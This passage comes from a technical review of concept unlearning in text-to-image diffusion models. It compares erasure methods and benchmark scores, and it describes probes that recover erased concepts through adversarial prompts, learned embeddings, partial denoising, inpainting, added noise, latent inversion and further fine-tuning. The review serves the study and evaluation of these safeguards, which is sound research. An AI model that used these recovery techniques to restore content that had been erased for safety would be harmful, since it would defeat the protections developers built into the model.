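The thresholds are arbitrary, and TRuST misses by less than four points. If the NP threshold were 75%, one method would succeed. The wider pattern doesn't depend on the exact threshold, since all the methods that keep more than 80% of their neighbours have a UA of 80.6% to 82.6%.

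Averages can also hide successes on particular targets, such as SEOT's on the castle. There may be others, since Wang and colleagues publish per-target results for only seven of the thirteen methods, not including UCE or TRuST. UCE might have passed on one or two targets, because its UA and NP vary so much between them.

The trade-off is also much milder than STEREO's result suggests. CPE removes the target about as well and keeps 71.9% of the neighbours instead of 18.0%, so most of the damage STEREO does is avoidable. STEREO's published UA of 99.8% also seems too high, because its five separate scores (100%, 99.5%, 100%, 93% and 100%) average 98.5%. With that correction, CPE beats STEREO on both measures, and the frontier consists of UCE, SEOT, TRuST and CPE.

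Moving along that frontier from UCE to CPE raises UA by 19 points and lowers NP by about 17. The drop in NP is a real loss, but part of it depends on which concepts count as neighbours. A model that no longer draws kittens after unlearning "cat" scores lower on NP, even though many users would want that result.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

SalUn has the highest retention of any method for objects on *UnlearnCanvas*, where it keeps 96% in the target's domain. But in the later study it keeps only 58% of neighbours, the third-lowest score.

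The choice of retained concepts probably explains much of this, because few classes in *UnlearnCanvas* closely resemble any given target. Removing "dog" might harm the model's images of cats, but the benchmark has no classes for labradors or puppies, which Wang and colleagues do test.

The controls support this explanation. SalUn keeps 90.2% of unrelated controls but 58.4% of neighbours, with the same model and classifier for both. EraseDiff and SAeUron show the same pattern, with CP fairly close to their IRA on *UnlearnCanvas* and NP far lower.

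But a lack of close neighbours should make retention easier on *UnlearnCanvas*, so it can't explain why ESD and UCE do much worse there, and the setups must differ in some other way too. UCE's IRA is only 39%, compared with an NP of 89% in the later study.

The same method may have run at different strengths in the two studies. ESD and UCE have higher UA and lower retention on *UnlearnCanvas*, while SalUn and SEOT have higher UA and lower retention in the later study. Four of the six methods that appear in both studies therefore seem to have moved along their own trade-off between UA and retention.

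The settings could easily cause such a shift. Wang and colleagues trained ESD for a fifth as many steps as its inventors did. They also ran SAeUron with a single feature per target and set that feature to zero instead of reversing it.

The two studies also use different models and classifiers. *UnlearnCanvas* starts with its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion v1.5, while the later study uses the ordinary v1.4. The *UnlearnCanvas* classifier distinguishes a dog from 19 other objects, most of them unlike a dog. In the later study, CLIP chooses among 65 labels, including ten kinds of dog or dog-like animal, so it is more likely to mislabel a slightly wrong picture of a husky.

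Nobody has separated these causes, which would require running the same unlearned models through both tests. Until then, a method's rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it would do on the other. The later study is more useful to someone who cares about concepts close to the erased one, because *UnlearnCanvas* hardly tests them.

### Removing several concepts

Small losses can add up when a model has to forget many concepts. If each removal preserved 95% of what was left, and the losses were independent, six removals would leave 74% and fifty would leave 8%. If each preserved 99%, fifty removals would still leave only 61%.

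Ranjan and colleagues tested this by removing six styles in a row. They report that SurgUn's retention stays steady while that of competing methods falls. Their chart compares SurgUn with eight other methods but leaves out SAeUron, the method that retains styles best when only one is removed.

The chart also shows only the average of UA, IRA and CRA after each removal. If the sixth edit brought back part of the first style, high values for the other scores could hide this in the average. A sequential test should therefore report a separate UA for every style removed so far.

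Another approach is to remove all the targets in one edit. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026 preprint) presents ScaPre, a closed-form method that does this for up to 50 concepts in about two minutes. Methods such as UCE can also edit many concepts at once, but different targets may require conflicting changes to the shared cross-attention matrices.

ScaPre calculates each new key or value matrix $W$ from

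$$BW + WA = V^* C_E^\top$$

The columns of $C_E$ are the text embeddings of the targets, and $V^*$ contains the outputs that should replace theirs. $A$ penalizes directions in the text embeddings that the targets use heavily. $B$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight for each output channel. ScaPre sets each weight by measuring how much the channel's activity reveals about whether the prompt names a target. A final step partly restores the original matrix's pattern of correlations between outputs.

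These equations can't be the whole method. Deng and colleagues write that $V^*$ is often zero, for complete forgetting. The equation has only one solution, so if its right-hand side is zero, $W$ must be zero too. That would make the layer ignore every prompt, including those for retained concepts, and the formula for the final step would leave the matrix at zero. Their code presumably does something else, or their experiments use other values of $V^*$.

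The ScaPre paper tests the method by making a model forget ten classes, and then 50, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measures how often a classifier still recognises the targets, which is the reverse of UA. Its general quality score is CLIP's rating of how well pictures match ordinary captions.

| Method | Ten classes: targets still recognised | Ten classes: quality | 50 classes: targets still recognised | 50 classes: quality |
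|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.9% | 31.43 | 87.7% | 31.43 |
| ESD | 38.7% | 30.14 | 19.6% | 28.21 |
| MACE | 78.5% | 31.02 | 78.9% | 31.23 |
| UCE | 8.5% | 29.45 | 0.0% | 22.23 |
| RECE | 4.9% | 29.27 | 0.0% | 21.78 |
| ScaPre | 0.8% | 30.43 | 3.9% | 29.41 |

The quality scores show that the UCE and RECE models have collapsed and can no longer draw much of anything, so they appear to forget all 50 classes perfectly. ScaPre removes nearly all the targets and loses about two points of quality. Some loss is probably a sign of success, because the 50 classes include pizza, bananas, umbrellas and traffic lights, which often appear in everyday captions. A model that has forgotten pizza should match a caption about pizza less well.

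Deng and colleagues combine forgetting and quality into one score, UQ, after rescaling each by its mean and spread across the methods compared. Adding or dropping a method therefore changes every method's score. For the ten classes, Forget-Me-Not scores 37.35 and UCE scores 37.23, even though the targets remain recognisable in 71.9% of Forget-Me-Not's images and only 8.5% of UCE's.

Their test on similar concepts is more informative about collateral damage. It has five groups of five ImageNet classes, and in each group the model should forget two and keep three. For example, it should forget golden and Labrador retrievers but keep German shepherds, Chesapeake Bay retrievers and pugs.

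| Method | Targets still recognised | Similar classes still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| ESD | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| ScaPre | 5.8% | 76.3% |

ESD's edit is hardly selective, since it reduces both columns by about a third. ScaPre keeps about 88% of the original model's accuracy on the similar classes. It does best on cats and dogs, where it keeps about 95%, and worst on balls. After it removes soccer balls and volleyballs, recognition of ping-pong balls falls from 94.2% to 60.8%.

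Taken at face value, ScaPre passes both of the thresholds that no method passed in the thirteen-method study, even with several targets, which would suggest that the apparent frontier is partly a limit of the methods tested. But ScaPre's neighbours are sibling classes, such as other breeds, which should be easier to spare than subtypes of the target. Many of Wang and colleagues' neighbours are subtypes, such as a labrador for "dog".

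The detailed results also show a pattern that separate measurements shouldn't produce. Across all 25 similar classes and targets, Forget-Me-Not's score is exactly 6, 7 or 8 points below the original model's, to the first decimal, and ESD's is a whole number of points below it, from 24 to 30. I would not rely on the comparison with older methods until someone repeats it, and ScaPre's own scores need independent confirmation too.

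### Reading one method's scores

ESD's results for "dog" in the thirteen-method study show how much a single row can and can't tell us.

| Measure | Original model | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
| UA | 0% | 75.0% |
| IRR | 27.0% | 17.5% |
| IRA | 78.92% | 74.15% |
| NP | 100% | 93.51% |
| CP | 100% | 96.0% |

A UA of 75% means that CLIP labelled 25 of 100 pictures as dogs. With so few pictures, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

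CLIP also makes mistakes. In the check on labelled pictures mentioned earlier, it missed one dog in ten, and it also wrongly called 0.25% of the other pictures dogs. If the true share of dogs is $p$, we should expect

$$0.25 = 0.90\,p + 0.0025\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p \approx 0.276$, so about 28 of the 100 pictures show a dog and the corrected UA is about 72%. The original model's UA of 0% also looks doubtful, because if CLIP misses one dog in ten, a model that always draws dogs should have a UA of about 10%.

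The correction may still be too small. The labelled pictures showed only the five targets, so the check did not measure how often CLIP gives a dog a more specific label, such as "labrador" or "puppy". Such a label would be counted as forgetting.

The methods produce different pictures, so classifier error could differ between them, although Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't because all the methods use the same classifier. For example, CLIP could misclassify pictures more often for a method that leaves distorted dogs than for one that draws either a normal dog or none. A check on clean pictures from the original model can't detect this difference.

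Retention looks good on average, with an NP of 93.5%, but four of the five neighbours could be unharmed while the fifth keeps only 67.5% of its accuracy. CP is 2.5 points higher than NP, but NP is based on 250 pictures and CP on 150, so the difference could easily be chance. There is little evidence that ESD harmed dog breeds more than cacti or jellyfish.

IRA can be used to check the other two scores, NP and CP, because it pools pictures of the same neighbours and controls with those of the rejected candidates. It falls to 94% of its original value, which fits an NP of 93.5% and a CP of 96%. STEREO's scores for the dog fail this check. Its CP of 64% implies about 96 correct pictures of controls, if the original model generated nearly all 150 correctly. Those alone would make IRA about 15%, but the published figure is 4.76%.

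ESD's least encouraging score is its IRR. ESD removes roughly three quarters of the dogs when the prompt names a dog, but only about a third when the prompt gives just a dog's usual surroundings, where the rate falls from 27.0% to 17.5%. ESD therefore preserves neighbouring concepts well partly because it leaves much of the dog concept intact.

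## Probing for the concept by routes other than its name

Suppose an unlearned model responds to the prompt "a photo of a horse" with a coherent picture of a barn. The model may have lost the ability to draw horses, or it may only have stopped connecting the word "horse" to them, since a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters. After ESD removed "dog", for example, dogs still appeared when prompts described only their usual surroundings.

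A probe looks for the target concept by a route other than its name, without changing the model's weights. The route can be a different input, part of a picture, extra noise or a particular starting point. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran several probes on the same seven unlearning methods, so we can check whether a method that resists one probe also resists the others.

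### Two accounts of erasure

Lu and colleagues describe two ways in which an edit could stop a model from drawing horses. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts how the prompt steers the picture towards a horse. Horse pictures remain as likely as before when nothing steers the model away from them. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes horse pictures less likely even without a prompt. The word "horse" still steers the model towards horses, but the model can't draw one and produces something similar instead, perhaps a cow.

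Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\nabla\log P(x\mid c) = \nabla\log P(x) + \nabla\log P(c\mid x)$$

Removal changes the first term on the right, which corresponds to the model's unprompted noise prediction, $\epsilon_\varnothing$. Avoidance changes the second term, which corresponds to the difference the prompt makes, $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$.

ESD mixes removal and avoidance. It is derived as a removal method, but its loss applies only when the prompt names the target. Unless the effect spreads to other prompts, the result is avoidance.

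Avoidance corresponds only roughly to lost access, and removal to lost content. A model could be extremely unlikely to generate horse pictures yet retain most of the information needed to generate them, so further training might bring them back quickly.

### Searching for another input

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten objects (including a church, a parachute and a tench) and three painting styles. Besides UCE, RECE, STEREO and both versions of ESD, Lu and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent (GA) and the task-vector method. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, which gives weights $\theta_{target}$, and then moves the original weights $\theta^*$ in the opposite direction:

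$$\theta_{new} = \theta^* - 1.75\,(\theta_{target} - \theta^*)$$

The table gives results from the May 2025 preprint. Each number is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognises the target object, except in the last row, which covers concepts the model should have kept. The original model scores about 78% on the targets.

| Probe | GA | Task vector | STEREO | RECE | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
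|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Learned embedding | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial prompt | 6.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Completion from step 5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| Completion from step 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
| Added noise | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
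| Retained concepts | 52.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 75.0 |

All seven methods look successful when tested only with the target's name. The next two rows show probes that search for another input that brings the target back. Textual inversion learns a new embedding from pictures of the target, and UnlearnDiffAtk finds adversarial prompts. These searches should succeed if an edit only disturbed the guidance from one name, but mostly fail if it made the pictures themselves improbable.

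With a learned embedding, the UCE model draws the target almost as often as the original model does. The three highest rates in this row are for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which change only the cross-attention weights. An edit there can block one name and leave the rest of the network able to draw the concept, which would explain the high rates. GA is at the other extreme, with a rate of 0.6% for both the learned embedding and the name.

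A positive result with textual inversion could also mean that the embedding supplied information the model lacked, since people normally use the technique to teach a model about an object from their own pictures. Ruling this out would require running the same search on a model that never learned the target. Even without that comparison, the large differences between unlearning methods must come from the edited models, because the search was the same for all of them.

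The resistant methods also do more damage to retained concepts. Each object was a retained concept when another was the target, so the original model should score near 78% in the last row too. Relative to that score, UCE keeps about 96% of the model's ability, while GA and STEREO keep about two thirds. This damage could lower their scores on every probe, but it can't explain a drop from 78% to 0.6%.

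### Supplying part of a picture

In the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues hide the middle of a picture of the target and have the erased model fill the gap. If erasure works by avoidance, the surroundings should help the model restore the target, whereas if it works by removal, the model should fill the gap with something else.

The classifier recognises the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the original model. The hidden square covers only 19% of the picture and the classifier sees all of it, so it could be recognising a church from the walls and steeple around the square. These rates therefore don't show on their own that every method failed. Scoring the same pictures with the square left blank would show how much the visible part contributes.

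CLIP scores for the hidden part alone are more useful. They fall from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for GA, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u therefore fills the gap with something less like the target than GA does, although it does much worse than GA on the other probes. The task-vector model still fills in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but a model might continue the swirls around a gap without having learned Van Gogh's style.

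In the completion probe, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest, so the erased model may start with the rough shape of a church. It should often be able to finish the church if the edit only disturbed guidance, but the picture should turn into something else if churches have become improbable.

This probe finds traces of the concept that adversarial prompts miss. RECE's rate is 7.2% with adversarial prompts but 36.5% when the original model does five steps. STEREO's rate is 3.2% at five steps and 21.2% at ten. GA and the task-vector method have low rates at both five and ten steps.

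The more steps the original model does, the less the erased model has to contribute. If the original did all 50, every method would fail the test. The low rates for GA show that ten steps from the original aren't enough on their own to produce a recognisable church, but the rates might be low because GA damaged the model so much that it can't finish any picture. One could check by giving the GA model with "church" removed an unfinished picture of a French horn. If it finished the horn but not the church, general damage would be an unlikely explanation.

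Lu and colleagues took the idea of partial completion from *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024). That paper is a white-box analysis, so its tests use the model's internals as well as its prompts and pictures. It argues that existing unlearning methods had concealed concepts instead of making models forget them. In this report's terms, it argues that the models had lost access to the concept but kept its content.

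Murari Mandal co-wrote both that critique and the SurgUn paper. Ranjan and colleagues cite the critique when they discuss the limits of earlier methods, but none of their four robustness tests is a completion probe. The tests cover related concepts, sequential removal, paraphrases and adversarial prompts, so they don't establish that SurgUn avoids the problem.

### Adding noise and steering the picture

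Another probe keeps the target's name as the prompt and adds random noise after each denoising step. An edit may steer the model only slightly away from the pictures it is meant to avoid, and the noise may carry it back. If the edit has removed the concept, the noise should recover few such pictures.

GA and STEREO again do well, at 2.7% and 1.1%, while ESD-x has the highest rate, 30.7%. Lu and colleagues also show pictures of a church that this probe recovered from GA and STEREO models after both input searches had failed.

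The averages exaggerate the effect of the noise, because the probe makes 24 pictures per prompt with different noise settings and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the target. The fair comparison is with the best of 24 ordinary pictures. If each picture had an independent 1% chance of showing the target, which is ESD-u's rate for the name alone, the chance that at least one of 24 would show it is $1 - 0.99^{24}$, or about 21%. That is not far below the 27.7% measured with the probe. This estimate is rough because pictures from the same starting noise aren't independent.

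A smaller comparison suggests that the choice of sampler matters too. The low rates for the target's name come from a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start. With two standard samplers that do add noise, the target appears in 13% to 14% of ESD-u's pictures and 17% to 18% of UCE's. If these rates count single pictures and not the best of several, changing the sampler alone lowers ESD-u's UA from 99% to about 86%.

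The version published at NeurIPS adds a probe that uses a classifier trained on noisy latents. At each step, the classifier estimates whether the unfinished image contains the target, and the probe adjusts the latent to raise that estimate. On their project page, Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the target even in models where other probes had failed. But the classifier has also learned what the target looks like, so it could be supplying some of the missing information. Running the probe on a model that never learned the target would show how much the classifier contributes.

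### What replaces the target

Lu and colleagues also tracked the images that the target concept's prompt produced as the erasure became stronger. If erasure makes images of the target unlikely but leaves the prompt's guidance intact, the prompt should keep steering the model to the same area, where it produces the closest thing it still can. If erasure disrupts the guidance, the replacement images should vary more.

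GA and the task-vector method did tend to produce one replacement. ESD-x and ESD-u produced more varied pictures, similar to those the model generates without a prompt, and strengthening the edit changed them less and less. By this reasoning, the varied pictures SurgUn produces for an erased style would point to avoidance, although Ranjan and colleagues interpret them as a sign of redistributed representations.

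This is the weakest of the probes because, as Lu and colleagues accept, avoidance can also produce consistent replacements. For instance, the method of Kumari and colleagues trains the model to treat the target's prompt like that of a chosen anchor concept, so we would expect a consistent replacement whatever had happened to the model's knowledge of the target.

They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is good for UCE and ESD-x, which do badly on nearly every probe, and fairly good for ESD-u. RECE and STEREO are harder to classify because their results depend so much on the probe. GA looks most like removal, but it trains on pictures with captions, so its loss doesn't directly show that the pictures became less likely without a prompt.

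A more direct test would be to add noise to pictures of the target and measure how well the original and erased models predict that noise when the prompt is empty. If erasure removed the concept, the error should rise more for the target's pictures than for other pictures. If the erased model only avoids the concept, the error should change little.

### Running the model backwards

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) start with a picture of the target and look for noise from which the erased model would produce it. A deterministic sampler always turns the same starting noise and prompt into the same picture, so the process can be run approximately in reverse, which is called latent inversion. They argue that if a model has forgotten churches, no probable starting noise should give a good picture of one.

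The test has four steps.

1. Encode a picture of the target as a latent $z_0$.
2. Run the erased model's denoising process in reverse, with the picture's caption as the prompt, to find the starting noise $z_T$.
3. Generate a picture from $z_T$ with the same model and compare it with the one from step 1.
4. Calculate how probable $z_T$ is under the normal distribution from which samplers draw their starting noise.

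The comparison in step 3 uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. A higher number means a closer copy. Rusanovsky and colleagues count 25 dB as high quality, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 5.6% of the full brightness range.

For step 4, the starting noise consists of $k = 16{,}384$ numbers, and its negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z_T) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\|z_T\|^2$$

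This depends only on the length of the vector. Ordinary starting noise has a length close to $\sqrt{k} = 128$, which gives a value of about 23,250. A vector of zeros has the highest likelihood, but the model generates a poor image from it because random noise almost never has that length.

Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measure how typical the noise is. They take the distance between the values for the target's pictures and those for ordinary noise, then divide it by the same distance for a reference set of everyday photographs. A ratio of 1 means the target's pictures are as typical as the reference set. A high ratio is supposed to indicate erasure.

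They tested nine unlearning methods. The table compares two of them with the unedited model.

| Target | PSNR: original | PSNR: ESD | PSNR: AdvUnlearn | Ratio: original | Ratio: ESD | Ratio: AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.71 | 28.76 | 28.71 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.47 | 32.47 | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
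| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93 | 28.97 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.61 | 27.27 | 27.61 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.33 |

The erased models reproduce the pictures about as well as the original model does, and the starting noise is usually about as typical as the original's. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models still contain information about the concepts.

The ratio seems to depend more on the choice of pictures than on erasure. The original model already scores 0.52 for the tench, so a ratio below 1 does not by itself show that a method blocked the text without making the model forget, as has been suggested. The highest ratio for any erased model here, 2.43 for the parachute after ESD, is only slightly above the original model's 2.17. It is therefore more useful to compare each erased model with the original on the same pictures, and this comparison shows little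 change for most methods.

### Could it copy a picture it never learned?

The PSNR for the tench is the same to two decimal places in the original model and all seven erased models tested on it. The autoencoder probably sets this value, because every picture passes through it and the unlearning methods don't change it. If so, inversion must be almost exact in every model. That could mean that all of them retain a representation of a tench, or that inversion can reproduce almost any photograph, whether or not the model has learned its subject.

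As a check, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model that had unlearned churches. The reconstruction was poor, with a PSNR of 15 dB, compared with 26.3 dB for the intact picture. The noise from the inversion also had a higher negative log-likelihood, about 23,890 compared with 23,050. The standard deviation for ordinary noise is about 90, so the scrambled picture's value is roughly seven standard deviations above the mean and the intact picture's is about two below.

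So inversion can't copy everything equally well. But shuffling also destroys the edges and textures that most photographs have in common, so the check doesn't show that copying a church requires knowledge of churches. Two other controls would be more informative:

- Invert pictures of churches with a model trained without any churches. If it copies them as well as the erased model does, a successful copy says little about memory.
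- Invert realistic pictures of an invented object that no model has seen. A good copy would show that inversion works for unfamiliar things.

Rusanovsky and colleagues report neither. Inversion can still help compare an erased model with the original, but it can't alone show that the erased model retains the target concept.

The probability of the starting noise is also different from the probability of the picture. For a deterministic, reversible sampler, the two are related by

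$$\log p(z_0) = \log p(z_T) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial z_0}\right|$$

The second term on the right reflects how large a region of starting noise leads to pictures close to this one. Suppose unlearning reduced the share of starting noise that produces a church to one in a billion. The noise that still produces one could have an ordinary length of 128, so it would look probable in this test, even though the model would almost never draw a church.

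In a second experiment, Rusanovsky and colleagues searched for several starting points that produce the same picture. Beginning with unrelated photographs, they found at least ten per picture that were far apart but gave close copies of it. For churches after ESD, the average cosine distance between these points was 0.62. They suggest that the number of such points may make complete erasure intractable. But the distance is almost the same in the unedited model, 0.63, and even many separate points can make up a tiny share of a space with 16,384 dimensions.

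*Memory Self-Regeneration* also uses inversion to look for traces of an erased concept. Its results need the same comparison with pictures or models for which no memory could exist.

### How SurgUn resists adversarial prompts

Ranjan and colleagues report that adversarial prompts bring back what SurgUn removed about 6% to 20% of the time, less often than for the other methods in their comparison. SurgUn therefore blocks more than the target's ordinary name, but it doesn't block every route to the concept.

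It is hard to infer more than that from adversarial prompts alone. RECE's 7.2% in the tests by Lu and colleagues would look similarly good, but a learned embedding recovers the target 58.2% of the time. The two papers used different attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but RECE's results show that a method can resist one kind of search and fail against another.

SurgUn might do better than RECE on the other probes, because its loss includes the same push away from the target's pictures as GA's, and GA is the most resistant method overall. But SurgUn confines that push to one attention block.

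A completion probe with an empty prompt would help distinguish between the two explanations of how SurgUn works. If forgetting comes from distractors competing for the word "horse", the model should still be able to complete a partly formed image of a horse when the prompt doesn't mention one. If forgetting comes mostly from the push away from horse pictures, the model may have lost that ability too.

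### What each result can establish

The table applies only to models that still draw retained concepts reasonably well, since a badly damaged model would give negative results on almost any probe. A "naive model" is one that never learned the target.

| Probe | Positive result: the target returns | Negative result: it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt | Access through the name is lost, but some content probably survives | This search found no route; content may survive |
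| Learned embedding | Content survives if the same search does worse on a naive model | Fits lost content, but a different search might succeed |
| Inpainting | Content survives if a naive model can't fill the gap equally well | Fits lost content, or surroundings that give too little help |
| Completion | Content survives if a naive model can't finish the same picture | Fairly good evidence of lost content if the model can finish pictures of retained concepts |
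| Added noise | Access is only partly lost if the target appears more often than in a naive model given as many attempts | Weak evidence of lost content, because random noise may miss the target |
| Classifier guidance | Content survives if the classifier can't produce the target from a naive model | Fits lost content, or steering that is too weak |
| Latent inversion | Content survives only if a naive model makes worse copies | Strong evidence of lost content if the model still copies other pictures well |

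Tracing what the model generates in place of the target doesn't fit these columns, because it doesn't involve trying to recover the target. Varied replacements suggest that the model has lost access to the concept, and a consistent replacement suggests that it has lost the content itself, but the training objective can produce either pattern directly.

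## Testing whether the concept comes back with further training

People who download an open image model often train it further, for example to teach it a new art style. This training could bring back an unlearned concept, even if no prompt did so beforehand. The usual standards for unlearning cover only the model before it is trained again. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, lists three requirements for an effective method: the target disappears, its synonyms disappear too, and unrelated concepts stay intact.

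A relearning test trains the unlearned model further and checks at intervals how often it generates the target. Unlike the probes above, this test changes the weights. The training images can show the target or something else, and these two versions measure somewhat different things.

### Savings

Ebbinghaus measured savings in people by comparing how long a list took to learn the first time and the second. That doesn't work for an image model, which first learned about horses as a small part of training on billions of pictures. The comparison has to be with a naive model, one that never learned the target:

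$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps until the target appears in a fixed share of generated pictures, such as 70%. Both models must use the same training pictures, learning rate and batch size.

If an unlearned model needs 50 training steps to draw horses again and a naive model needs 400, savings are 1 − 50/400, or 87.5%, so much of what the unlearned model knew about horses must have survived. If the naive model needed only 60 steps, savings would be about 17%, even though the unlearned model relearned horses just as quickly. Fast relearning therefore proves little without the baseline, because image models learn new things quickly anyway. For example, people routinely use DreamBooth to teach a model about their own pet from a handful of pictures.

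If a naive model is too expensive to train, researchers can instead time how long the unlearned model takes to learn a comparable new concept, such as a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's training data was collected. The test should use several characters, because any one of them could be unusually easy or hard to learn.

Savings can also be negative, meaning that the unlearned model learns the target more slowly than a naive one. Competitors might be interfering with the target, or unlearning might have damaged the model so badly that it learns everything slowly. Teaching the same new character to the original model would help separate these explanations, because a generally damaged model should also learn the new character more slowly than the original does.

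### Training on the target

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects and five painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then tried to restore them in two ways. The first was DreamBooth, with 500 steps of training on pictures of the target under a new, rare token. The second was ESD in reverse, with about 200 steps. To restore "church", for example, it trains the model's prediction towards

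$$\epsilon_{\text{building}} + \gamma\,(\epsilon_{\text{church}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects, averaged over all ten.

| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

(The text of the paper gives 59.03% for UCE after reversed ESD, but the ten separate scores average 48.8%.)

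Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. Their results show that neither method prevents someone from restoring an erased object through further training. But they don't show that the erased models still contained the object, because there was no comparison with a model that had never learned it. DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts, so it could presumably teach such a model to draw a church too.

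Reversed ESD may be better evidence because it uses no pictures of churches, but that depends largely on which model supplies the three predictions in the formula. Liu and Zhang write that the procedure uses signals within the erased model, but their notation suggests that the predictions come from the original. The earlier numerical example suggests that they have to. In that example, the original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the target's name, while the ESD model predicted −0.1 with the name. The bracket is therefore 0.3 for the original and −0.3 for the erased model, so an ESD model following its own predictions would move even further from the target. If the original model supplied the predictions, the erased model was copying a model that could still draw churches, which would explain why the recovered accuracy is so close to the original's.

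Some of the recovered scores look more like the result of new learning than of recovered knowledge. The original model draws a recognisable chain saw in 77.3% of pictures, compared with 98.5% for the UCE model after DreamBooth. For Caravaggio's style, CLIP similarity falls from 0.226 to 0.099 with ESD, then rises to 0.971 after DreamBooth. Liu and Zhang interpret this as restoration beyond the original level. However, CLIP similarity between a picture and a text is rarely far above 0.3, so the DreamBooth scores for styles probably measure something else, perhaps the similarity between two pictures.

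Which method is easier to reverse also depends on the procedure. ESD models recover more with reversed ESD, and UCE models recover more with DreamBooth. The UCE model still drew golf balls in 68.5% of pictures before DreamBooth training, but in only 15% afterwards. Accuracy after one procedure is therefore a poor measure of how much of a concept survived.

Restoring an object took four to seven minutes on one graphics card. But Liu and Zhang timed this on the cassette player, which the classifier recognises in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures, so there was little to restore. The times also seem to be for complete training runs, so calculating savings would require scores at intermediate steps to show when the object came back.

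### Training on something else

A removed concept can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. They point out that developers often update a model in small steps, some to teach it new concepts and others to remove old ones. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, they found that training on seemingly unrelated pictures could undo an earlier removal.

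This version of the test should be easier to interpret. If the new pictures contain no horses, a model never trained on horses shouldn't learn to draw them from those pictures. If the unlearned model starts to draw horses again, the knowledge was probably already there. The strength of this evidence depends on how unrelated the pictures are to horses.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, ran such a test on several methods. For each target, a language model listed ten other concepts, from closely related to almost unrelated. For the golf ball, these were:

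1. golf club
2. golf tee
3. driving range
4. miniature golf
5. tennis ball
6. baseball glove
7. soccer ball
8. frisbee
9. yoga mat
10. piano keyboard

The test trains the unlearned model on one concept after another, with eight passes through each concept's set of pictures. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, generated 50 pictures of each concept, and a classifier removed any that showed the target. The revival point is the number of concepts after which the target counts as having returned, meaning that it appears in more than 30% of pictures and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's.

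The table shows how often a classifier found the target in 100 pictures generated from prompts that named it. For the original model, it found the target in 98% to 100% of pictures.

| Target | Method | Before | After 4 concepts | After 7 | After 10 | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 53% | 54% | 4 |
| Golf ball | SalUn | 0% | 35% | 53% | 46% | 3 |
| Golf ball | MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% | Never |
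| Golf ball | UCE | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11% | Never |
| Golf ball | Receler | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | Never |
| Dog | ESD | 18% | 91% | 98% | 100% | 2 |
| Dog | MACE | 28% | 21% | 17% | 49% | 9 |
| Dog | UCE | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | Never |
| Dog | Receler | 0% | 8% | 19% | 22% | Never |
| Pikachu | ESD | 0% | 22% | 23% | 39% | 8 |
| Pikachu | UCE | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | Never |
| Van Gogh's style | SalUn | 15% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 1 |
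| Van Gogh's style | Receler | 0% | 7% | 7% | 13% | Never |

Two other methods have a revival point of zero for the golf ball. With one of them, by Kumari and colleagues, golf balls still appeared in 63% of pictures before any further training, so there was little forgetting to reverse.

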